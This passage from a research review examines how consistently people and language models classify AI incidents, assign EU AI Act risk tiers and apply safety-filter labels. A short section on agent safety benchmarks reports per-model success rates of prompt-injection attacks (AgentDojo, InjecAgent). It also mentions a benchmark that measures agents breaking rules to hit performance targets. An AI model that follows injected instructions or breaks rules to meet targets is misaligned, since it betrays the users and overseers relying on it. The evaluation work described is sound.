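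Bieringer and colleagues also revised their scheme, after two of them had coded 16 incidents. Three of them then coded five more and still disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of the three had much less background than the third. Most new users of a scheme would have as little background in harm as those two.

Nobody seems to have had a scheme's authors and outsiders code the same incidents. Having written the scheme plausibly gives raters an advantage, but this hasn't been measured because the studies with outside raters also used different cases and asked different questions.

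### Kind of harm and degree of harm

Kim and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between judging type and judging severity, because the same four people rated the same 175 prompts on both. Alpha was 0.86 for the type of disability, 0.63 for how harmful the prompt was, and between 0.43 and 0.56 for three aspects of severity: urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person. But the type of disability was easy to judge because many prompts name it, such as one about how a blind person can cook an egg.

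The raters ranked the categories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their median ratings of harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. Someone could use these ratings with some confidence to identify the worst categories, but a rule to report everything rated above 3 would give very different results depending on who applied it. Kim and colleagues also report that each rater gave the highest scores to categories close to their own experience of disability, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings.

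Rating harms that haven't happened yet may be harder still. In the 2024 research on Farsight, a tool that helps people foresee harms from an AI application they are designing, agreement was only 0.14 on how likely a harm was and 0.09 on how severe it would be. Those scores and MIT's 0.31 suggest that one person's severity rating is a poor basis for deciding which incidents deserve attention.

But people can also disagree about type. In the second part of Kim and colleagues' study, two raters judged whether each chatbot reply was harmful or safe, and disagreed about 143 of 525. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. Kappa was only 0.18 for erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters, and 0.09 for replies that pity or glorify disabled people. Kim and colleagues attribute such disagreements to contested community norms. That makes sense, since it is easier to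 check whether advice would burn someone's hand than whether a sympathetic sentence is condescending.

The figures are very uncertain because they come from about 30 replies per category. Raters also disagreed most often about other categories, such as denial of human rights (a third of replies), so the kappas for pity and erasure may be so low partly because one of the two answers was rare. Still, the disagreements affected the study's main result. Raters had labelled 17.5% of the undisputed replies harmful, but after a fifth person settled the disputes, the share for all replies was 23.6%.

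### Missing facts

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database's editors report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators using CSET's scheme but did not eliminate it. One reason is that annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. These differences matter especially for intangible harms, which often depend on social norms.

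Coders can also disagree because public reports often lack technical detail and don't say how many people a system affected. Coders then have to guess or leave a blank, and two careful people can easily choose differently. Jiao and colleagues could not classify the harm to the individual child in 112 of their 1,331 incidents because the reports gave too little detail.

Mandatory reporting would help, but Paeth and colleagues point out that even a company may lack the facts if it kept poor logs or a customer modified the system. Some questions also have no observable answer. For example, CSET's coders must decide whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

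Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, suggest a way to apply GMF, the scheme for classifying technical causes, to reports that give little detail. Annotators look up similar incidents that others have already labelled, and use those labels as a guide to the likely technology and failure. This should make the labels more consistent, but an early mistake could spread to every similar case. It would also make a test of agreement less informative, because two annotators who consulted the same labels would not be working independently.

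People may not even agree on what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that an editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family, and that nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended.

Agreement studies mostly avoid this problem by giving every rater the same list of cases, but it can matter a great deal in practice. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in the OECD's incident monitor that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm in the United States in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

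### When only one label is allowed

Many schemes allow only one label per incident, even when several fit. In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues recorded the main failure as poor reliability. They also note that no human had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, so another coder could reasonably have chosen inadequate oversight instead.

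Suppose two coders agree on all the facts of an incident and consider two categories equally good. If each must choose one and picks at random, they will disagree half the time. Their agreement score will be low because of the single-label rule. AIAAIC's coders could record both categories. The MIT team required one domain per incident in its pilot, but suggests that future raters could score how relevant each domain is.

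Jiao and colleagues' coders disagreed most about whether a system had violated the norms of its setting or broken governance rules, and about whether someone's use of it was improper or malicious. These disagreements make the ranking of individual failures uncertain because they involve the three most common failures in the data: norm violations (398 incidents), malicious use (228) and governance failures (227).

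However, each disputed boundary lies within a broader group. Norm violations and governance failures both count as deployment problems, and improper and malicious use both count as misuse. Confusing two categories in the same group doesn't change the group totals, which are 779 for deployment, 297 for misuse and 196 for failures of the model itself. The main finding, that most reported harm to children involves something other than a defective model, is therefore much more reliable than the scores alone would suggest.

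### Can language models do it instead?

Language models can classify thousands of reports using the same instructions, but the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. Bieringer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's agreement with their human coders was about 0.55, compared with an average of 0.71 among the humans, and advised using language models only to support human annotators. But in MIT's pilot, several models matched or beat the human baseline on three of the five schemes without any changes to the instructions.

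Mengesha and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. On whether an incident fully matched the description, the average kappa between the model and a human was 0.69 for self-driving cars and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between humans. They call this a sanity check because it rests on one run of one model and a handful of raters. One person agreed with the model perfectly on chatbots, possibly because that person had seen the model's labels. If the average of 0.81 includes this pair, the other three pairs averaged about 0.75.

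The overall score also did not show how well the model did on each part of the label, because a full match required both the right kind of vehicle and the right kind of harm. For self-driving cars, the model did well on the vehicle (0.77, against 0.67 between humans) but poorly on the harm (0.51, against 0.80 between humans).

A model can also beat the human baseline while being less accurate than the reviewers. In MIT's pilot, the baseline measured agreement between the two reviewers, while each model's score measured its agreement with the consensus they reached after discussion. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on 64% of incidents and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If discussion always leads them to the right answer, a model that is right 70% of the time will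 match the consensus on 70% of incidents. It will beat the baseline even though it makes 50% more mistakes than either reviewer.

A fairer comparison would measure how often a third reviewer, who took no part in the discussion, matched the consensus. The problem is especially serious for severity, because the human baseline was only 0.31. A model could score well above that and still be too unreliable to decide which incidents a regulator should investigate.

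Consistency doesn't establish accuracy either. The MIT team ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, repeating its classification 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity.

A model that is consistently wrong can distort statistics more than several people who make different mistakes. If some coders wrongly file accidents as malicious use and others do the reverse, their errors will partly cancel out in the totals. A model that consistently files accidents as malicious use will inflate that total, however many incidents it classifies. In MIT's pilot, errors on AI Act tiers were fairly balanced, with 43% too high and 57% too low, but those figures combine many models and prompts, so a particular model could still err mostly in one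 direction.

A system can find the right incidents and still miscount the harms. For a question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues' system found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From these, it estimated two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described widespread problems rather than single events.

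More capable models should make fewer errors of this kind, and clearer instructions can specify which label to use when two fit. But neither can supply facts missing from the reports, such as whether the caller in the 2019 fraud really used AI.

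## Can practitioners tell which EU AI Act risk tier a system falls in?

Practitioners find it easier to classify a system with one clear purpose than one that has several uses or forms part of a regulated product. Nobody seems to have measured how often practitioners choose the right tier under the final law. In MIT's pilot, two reviewers agreed on the tiers with a weighted kappa of 0.56, but they classified only 10 incidents and their answers had no consequences.

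A company's legal duties under the Act depend on its system's risk tier. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites a 2021 estimate, prepared for the European Commission, that a firm of 50 people would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. A firm that wrongly treats a high-risk system as low-risk avoids that cost but risks a fine, and people whose job or loan applications the system assesses lose the Act's protections.

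### How the Act assigns a tier

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the Act's rules into a web tool that asks one question after another. With the legal changes of 2026 included, the questions are roughly these:

1. **Does the Act apply?** The software must meet the Act's definition of an AI system and have some connection to the EU. Military systems are among the exceptions.
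2. **Does Article 5 ban the practice?** The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring. The newest ban, on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026.
3. **Is it high-risk because of a product?** Under Article 6(1), this applies to an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Annex I lists the relevant product laws.
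4. **Is it high-risk because of its use?** Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring people's credit.
5. **Does Article 6(3) exempt it?** This can release a system from the high-risk tier, but only if it got there through Annex III.
6. **Does Article 50 require transparency?** The duties cover systems that talk to people directly, generate synthetic content, recognise emotions or categorise people by their biometric data.

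Under Article 6(3), a system can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a human assessment. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) adds that the system must not materially influence the decision, and that a system that profiles people can never be exempt. A tool that removes duplicate job applications could therefore be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants could not.

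A system can fall in more than one tier, because transparency duties can apply on top of high-risk duties. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers would have both kinds of duty. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, treats it as high-risk in other settings, and also requires transparency. A test that allows only one tier per system would therefore record a disagreement if one practitioner labelled the interviewing chatbot "high risk" and another labelled it "transparency", even though both are correct.

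### Counting high-risk systems in Germany

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 106 AI systems while the law was still under negotiation. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk tier, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Most of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the final law changed the classification rules.

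The appliedAI Institute's later study applied the final law to 628 German AI startups. A language model searched the web for descriptions of their products and produced a list of 2,451 uses of AI. Five models, including ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then voted on the tier of each use, and two people checked the results. The study gave each startup the tier of its riskiest use.

| Tier of the riskiest use | Startups | Share of those classified |
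|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0 | 0% |
| High risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Could not be classified | 69 | – |

The unclear share was 11%, compared with 40% in 2023, but the two studies used different samples and methods, so the drop doesn't show that the law became clearer. For many of the 69 unclassified startups, the risk tier was unclear only to outsiders. One sells software that predicts how batteries will behave, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. Outsiders can't tell from its public description whether it does, but the company presumably knows.

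The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the high-risk share is well above the 5% to 15% that the Commission predicted in 2021, but its published figure can't show that the Commission was wrong. The Commission predicted the share of AI applications, while the study measured the share of startups, which had about four uses of AI each. If only 7% of uses were high-risk and they were spread at random, about a quarter of startups would have at least one. High-risk uses probably cluster within companies, which would make their share higher than 7%. The study also didn't apply the Article 6(3) exemptions, so some of the 142 startups may not be high-risk.

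The reviewers' corrections show more about how hard the task is. The models put 197 of the 559 startups in the high-risk tier. The reviewers moved 55 of these to a lower tier and added no others. They accepted the models' label for 89.6% of startups, which the study calls the tool's accuracy. That measure is generous, because the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own and the calculation leaves out the 69 hardest cases. The study doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed, which would have been the most useful number for judging whether the tiers are clear.

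### Where practitioners hesitated

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner tested their tool on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while at least two researchers watched. The projects included software that controls heating in buildings and a system that looks for fights in video from trains. The other 67 then used the tool alone.

Some of the observed participants had trouble with the first step, deciding whether their software was an "AI system" at all. The term "safety component" was another obstacle, and a particularly risky one, because EU machinery law defines it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could commit the jingle fallacy, assuming that the shared term means the same thing in the AI Act, and get the wrong tier without feeling unsure.

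The question about regulated products takes even more knowledge to answer. Annex I refers to 20 product laws, and a user has to know which of them cover the product and whether they require an outside assessment. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with at least one question, and nine named this one.

Several participants also thought the question about banned practices covered possible misuse of their system, when it was only about intended use, and some chose the wrong tier as a result. Schnitzer and colleagues blame the wording of Article 5, which describes harmful actions and outcomes, while Article 6 describes kinds of system.

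Only half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up question said they felt confident using the tool without help. Users consulted definitions and worked examples most often. Only six of the 67 clicked to see an expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire they rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support. Perhaps most people had an easy case, and the few with a hard one really needed someone to ask.

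The study identifies the difficult questions but doesn't count the wrong answers. It also concludes that the tool's explanations support more consistent classification, but its design couldn't test this. Participants brought their own systems, so their answers couldn't be compared on a common set of cases, and no group used the tool without the explanations.

### Reading the high-risk requirements

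A company that finds its system is high-risk still has to work out what Articles 9 to 15 require. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits these articles into 87 requirements. Four raters then sorted the requirements by whether they address an AI-specific risk, prescribe a process or call for documentation.

The raters' overall agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was highest for documentation (0.73), lower for processes (0.66) and lowest for AI risks (0.61). One pair of raters reached only 0.46 on AI risks. This order makes sense because deciding whether a duty addresses an AI risk takes more judgement than seeing that a duty to print the provider's contact details in the instructions is about documentation.

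Newcomers would probably agree less than the four raters did. The raters all worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and they had practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, revising the instructions until kappa reached at least 0.61 for every category. The final test included those 21 requirements. Lawyers might also have read the text differently. The raters sorted requirements, so their score doesn't measure how well people can sort AI systems into tiers.

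### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months late. They explain the terms in Article 6 and give examples of systems that do and don't belong in the high-risk tier, the kind of help the practitioners used most.

Some of the examples are fairly precise. According to DLA Piper, the draft counts mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, so scoring people's credit for them is high-risk, but it excludes premium credit cards and special loans for leisure. In hiring, a tool is likely to be high-risk if it scores or filters individual candidates and recruiters rely on the result, but scheduling interviews is not enough to make it high-risk.

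The draft also covers general-purpose products such as chatbots. If a provider advertises its product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. If the advertising promotes use in recruitment, that use counts as intended even if the terms of service forbid it.

Clearer rules may increase the number of systems classed as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) says the Commission's draft interprets the test for outside assessment broadly, which brings substantially more systems into the high-risk tier. The appliedAI Institute finished its count before the draft came out, so a recount using the draft's interpretation could give a different total even if no startup had changed its product.

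The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026) reported that there was no formal timetable, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules apply. The final version, like the guidelines on prohibited practices, will not be binding.

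Lawmakers have postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules will start to apply to Annex III uses on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline updated in October 2026). The delay is partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

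### Vagueness and deliberate discretion

Guidance can settle some disagreements by giving an answer. Before the draft, two careful lawyers could have disagreed about whether a mortgage is an essential service, and now they have an example to follow. But guidance can also introduce new vague terms. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude certain software because of its "limited capacity" to analyse patterns. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the guidelines never define how limited the capacity has to be.

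Uncertainty also comes from choices the law leaves to the company. A system's tier depends largely on its *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The appliedAI Institute gives the example of software that plans staff shifts. It may be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, but can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. Experts who agree on this rule could still be unable to classify the product until the company decides its intended purpose.

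The high-risk requirements also leave room for judgement. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, prescribe processes. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to let providers identify the risks specific to their systems. Two companies with similar hiring tools could list different risks without either misreading the law, and scoring their lists for agreement would penalise them for using discretion the Act gives them.

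Whether a tool has "material influence" depends partly on how the term is defined and partly on how recruiters use the tool. The draft lists signs of it, such as producing a separate score for each candidate, but a ranking has much less influence where someone reads every application than where nobody looks beyond the first page. More examples would help with the definition, but only evidence from the workplace can show how people use the tool.

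### The cheaper tier

Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities, and have a financial reason to prefer a lower tier. The median startup in the appliedAI data had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, depending on its tier. If the 2021 cost estimate is right, compliance for one high-risk product would cost roughly 9% to 22% of that amount in the first year.

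The rules make some ways of avoiding the high-risk tier harder. A provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, where authorities can find it. Under the draft guidelines, splitting a hiring system into several harmless-looking tools won't change its tier if the tools together shape the decision. But a provider that decides its system isn't on the Annex III list has no exemption to register, so authorities may never hear of it. Fines, however, might lead a cautious company to choose the high-risk tier to be safe.

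None of these studies can show which motive is stronger, because the people classifying the systems had little to gain or lose. A regulator could find out by having independent reviewers classify a random sample of products from the full documentation, without seeing the provider's classification. The direction of the errors would matter more than the kappa, which treats a system placed too low the same as one placed too high.

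Errors can lean one way even when nobody is gaming the rules. The five language models in the appliedAI study had no money at stake, yet 57 of the reviewers' 58 corrections moved a startup to a lower tier. To test for gaming, the regulator would also need to have practitioners from other companies classify the same products, and check whether the providers chose lower tiers than they did.

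## Do safety filters and benchmarks mean the same thing by the same label?

The same label often means different things in different safety filters and benchmarks, especially when the label is broad. In a test at Cisco, one language model applied six definitions of "non-violent crime" to the same 392 conversations. The model gave opposite answers for 230 of the conversations under the two definitions that differed most.

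### From a definition to a score

A safety filter is a program that screens what people type into a chatbot, what the chatbot replies, or both. Its maker usually starts with a one- or two-sentence definition of each harm category, has people or language models label example conversations, and trains a small model on those labels. The filter then gives each new message a probability for each category and flags the message if any probability is above a threshold. A few newer filters, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, can take a definition as input with each message.

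A benchmark also starts from a category, but it consists of prompts meant to elicit that kind of harm from a model. The replies are then graded by rule, by a person or by another language model, and the score is usually the share that pass.

A label can change its meaning at any of these steps. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a coworker, and the chatbot refuses. A filter that judges requests will flag harassment and one that judges replies won't, even if both use the same definition. Customers can also set different thresholds, so a message with a 0.4 probability of harassment counts as harassment at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

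### Six definitions, one model

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each of 392 conversations from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, was harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime. They repeated this with six definitions of each category, keeping everything else fixed. Four definitions came from published taxonomies: OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard 3, AILuminate and Nvidia's AEGIS. Cisco wrote the other two, a paragraph and a much longer document that Berlin and Swanda call a constitution. Four people also labelled the conversations.

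For hate speech, the sources (including the human labels) differed from one another on only one to eight of the 392 conversations. For non-violent crime, the definitions differed on 82 to 230 conversations. Harassment fell in between.

Berlin and Swanda attribute this to the tight boundary of hate speech, which most definitions tie to protected characteristics such as race or religion. Non-violent crime ranges from piracy to hacking, and a one-paragraph definition can't settle every case. That is probably part of the reason, but HarmBench has no hate speech category, so it may contain very little hate speech. Two definitions that each flagged four conversations, with none in common, would also differ on only eight of 392. Kappa would have corrected for the agreement expected by chance when so few conversations are flagged.

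Much of the disagreement about non-violent crime may come from whether piracy is included. Cisco's constitution counts piracy as a non-violent crime. Llama Guard 3's definition doesn't mention it, and the filter has a separate category for intellectual property. Berlin and Swanda mention 100 cases similar to "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", which is about a quarter of the dataset, so changing how piracy is classified could change up to 255 labels per 1,000. A dataset with fewer questions about copyright might show much less disagreement.

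Some of the disagreement also comes from how Berlin and Swanda matched the taxonomies, and matching them differently would have produced different numbers. They combined AEGIS's categories for criminal planning, controlled substances and illegal weapons into one, which covers kidnapping, which most people would call violent, as well as alcohol and tobacco.

HarmBench's labels are no better as a reference. HarmBench has seven categories but gives no criteria for where one ends and the next begins, so users have to infer the boundaries from the examples. It spreads what other taxonomies call non-violent crime across at least four categories: illegal activity, cybercrime, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. Two open-source testing tools, Promptfoo and Garak, include HarmBench material, so a company that tests its filter with them may adopt HarmBench's boundaries without having seen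 them defined.

### Three people and three models

Berlin and Swanda also compared three of the human annotators with three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1). All six worked from the constitution. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each trio was not unanimous about the user's intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
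| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The difference for harassment is about two conversations out of 392, and for hate speech about four. Only the difference for non-violent crime is large, at 118 conversations versus 33, and piracy may explain much of it. Three of the four people did not flag the question about downloading a film, although the constitution covers it.

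People also tended to choose one category when two applied. One request asked for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs, and only two of the four people flagged it as harassment. The other two probably thought of it as hate speech, though it was both. The models judged each category in a separate run, so their answer for one category could not affect their answer for another. Asking people about one category at a time might close some of the gap between them and the models.

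### Labels that split and merge

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, had to match other companies' labels to their own when they built RabakBench, a test of safety filters in Singapore's languages. They tested 13 filters against six harm categories. Eleven of the filters have their own sets of categories, and these are some of the matches:

| Filter | Its label | RabakBench category |
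|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Harassment | Insults |
| OpenAI | Harassment/threatening | Physical violence |
| Amazon Bedrock | Hate | Hate |
| Microsoft Azure | Hate | Insults or hate |
| Llama Guard 3 | Defamation | Insults |
| Llama Guard 3 | Privacy | None |
| Perspective API | Toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity | Insults |
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical acts | Hate, insults and misconduct |

OpenAI's two kinds of harassment fall into different categories, while four of Perspective's labels fall into a single category. The label "hate" also has different meanings across filters. Azure's "hate" category can include insults unrelated to a protected group, but Amazon's apparently can't.

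Even an obvious-looking match can be wrong. RabakBench follows Singapore's list of protected traits, which doesn't include sexuality, so its guidelines class homophobic remarks as insults. OpenAI's definition of hate includes sexual orientation, but the table maps OpenAI's hate category only to RabakBench's. A filter that applied OpenAI's definition perfectly would therefore get lower category scores on RabakBench for labelling homophobic remarks as hate.

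Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the matching is imprecise. They mainly report whether each filter flagged a harmful text under *any* matched category, so a filter that flags the homophobic remark succeeds under either label. This compares filters more fairly, but a customer who wants to block threats and allow profanity learns little from it.

### Merging nine datasets

Researchers face the same problem when they pool labelled data. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined samples from nine safety datasets into GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 items. They first matched overlapping categories, such as one dataset's "violence and physical harm" and another's "violence, aiding and abetting", which left 19 categories. They then merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15.

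Mo and colleagues relabelled every item because they judged that converting the old labels to the new categories automatically would introduce "mismatch and noise". Some of the datasets also recorded only whether an item was safe, not its category. Three language models labelled each item independently, and Mo and colleagues accepted the result only if all three agreed on both the item's safety and its categories. The models agreed on 20,133 items. People decided the labels for the other 12,327, or 38%.

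That 38% measures disagreement among models using one taxonomy, so it doesn't measure how much the nine original datasets disagreed. People reviewed only the disputed items, so a mistake shared by all three models would have entered the benchmark uncorrected. Merging categories because they often occur together also removes a boundary that some users need, since a hiring program can discriminate without producing any hate speech.

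Existing filters were much better at detecting harm in GuardZoo than at assigning it to GuardZoo's categories. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 70% of items as safe or unsafe, but its average F1 across the categories was only 0.04. Training on GuardZoo's labels raised these scores to 88% and 0.69. Some of that improvement must come from learning GuardZoo's conventions, though the training presumably also taught the model to recognise unfamiliar harms.

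In GuardZoo, 35% of unsafe items fall into more than one category. A source dataset that allowed only one label per item would have recorded only part of the harm in these items, and no conversion table could recover the rest.

Other teams have reached the same conclusion about relabelling. *Omni-UBench* (2026) sorts its material into ten categories of its own because label standards vary so much between datasets. *SingGuard* (2026) keeps a disputed item only if several models eventually label it consistently. This makes the training data more consistent, but it probably discards many of the borderline cases on which definitions differ. Each merger also adds another taxonomy. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, adopts MLCommons' hazard categories instead, but notes that many organisations still use their own definitions.

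### Does the safest model depend on the benchmark?

For AI agents, the choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm asks an agent to do something harmful. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether it resists prompt injection. ODCV-Bench checks whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. Four of the models show the contrast, with higher scores being less safe:

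| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), which gives no sign that the benchmarks rank models alike.

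Much of this is unsurprising, because refusing a criminal request and resisting a hidden instruction are different abilities. Comparing AgentDojo with InjecAgent is a better test of whether method affects results, since both benchmarks cover the same category. Every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no InjecAgent attack did. The difference must therefore come from the attacks, the simulated environment or the scoring.

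Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it can hardly rank them, which also lowers the overall agreement. Li and colleagues defend the AgentDojo scores by noting that four of its simulated workplaces, such as banking and travel, rank the models similarly. But those workplaces share software and scoring rules, so a flaw in either could affect all four. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the similar rankings are evidence of reliability more than validity.

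Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that benchmarks can agree when they measure the same thing. They compared AgentHarm with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by jailbreak prompts. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, but the 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Some of this agreement could come from the grading method, because both tests used OpenAI models as graders.

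Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can create false patterns. Among seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, a test of risk recognition (correlation −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Li and colleagues' 12 models are therefore enough to show that particular rankings reverse, but not how any two benchmarks relate in general.

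The scoring formula alone can change a ranking. R-Judge's main score is F1 for detecting unsafe records, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would detect every unsafe record and score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. On balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight, the same program would score 0.5, no better than guessing.

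Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made the most direct attempt to separate the effect of a benchmark's category from the effect of its method. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently. In a regression predicting how similarly two benchmarks rank models, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared scoring format and 0.138 for a shared concept.

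Format therefore seems to matter about twice as much as concept. But this regression covered only benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and only refusal is about safety. Desai and colleagues also assigned the shared labels themselves, based on descriptions that were often vague, so some weak correlations may come from grouping benchmarks whose creators never claimed to measure quite the same thing.

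Their results for bias are easier to interpret. A benchmark's score for gender bias correlated more with its own score for racial bias than with other benchmarks' scores for gender bias. The 1934 ratings that schoolchildren gave one another for courtesy and honesty showed the same pattern. In one popular benchmark, BBQ, a model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy scores correlate more with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

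*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most safety benchmarks use a single fixed format, so any two often differ in both category and method. Separating the two effects properly would require testing each category in several formats.

### Do longer definitions buy agreement at the expense of validity?

Cisco addresses vague labels by writing much longer definitions, which it calls constitutions. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long and includes required elements, exclusions and worked examples. Berlin and Swanda tested the effect of this extra detail on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Six models labelled 1,200 conversations per category, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution.

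With the paragraph, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47 per 1,000 conversations, weighted to match ordinary traffic. With the constitution, they disagreed in about 1.5 per 1,000. The largest drop in disagreement was 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4, for GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus on harassing intent. The smallest was from 2.5 to 1.7, for Gemini and Opus on hateful content, a change well within the margin of error.

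Part of the improvement may come from the constitution's narrow definition of harassment, because raters have fewer chances to disagree when a definition flags fewer conversations. The definition requires every element of harassment to be unambiguously present, and it excludes fiction without a real target and anger directed at the AI. As few as 16 conversations in the study counted as harassment under it.

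A precise rule can also be consistently wrong. The first version of the harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it missed 65% of the conversations people had labelled as harassment, including 17 requests to fabricate defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 missed conversations as harassment. Later revisions raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.65, but the constitution still missed 48%.

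A rule can also fail to cover a case. One HarmBench request was for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was grossly inflated. Only one annotator in four flagged it as hate speech. Berlin and Swanda concede that their constitution doesn't address genocide denial, so raters who stuck to the document could all agree that the request was fine.

Berlin and Swanda have an interest in the result, because they work for Cisco's AI security business and wrote the winning definition. For non-violent crime, the human labels matched the constitution more closely than any other definition, but the annotators had been told to use the constitution. Outsiders can't repeat the test with the same documents, which Cisco says it doesn't publish because they contain harmful examples. Berlin and Swanda also explain that customers switch off filters that block too many legitimate conversations.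 That is a good commercial reason to define harassment narrowly, but it isn't evidence about what harassment is.

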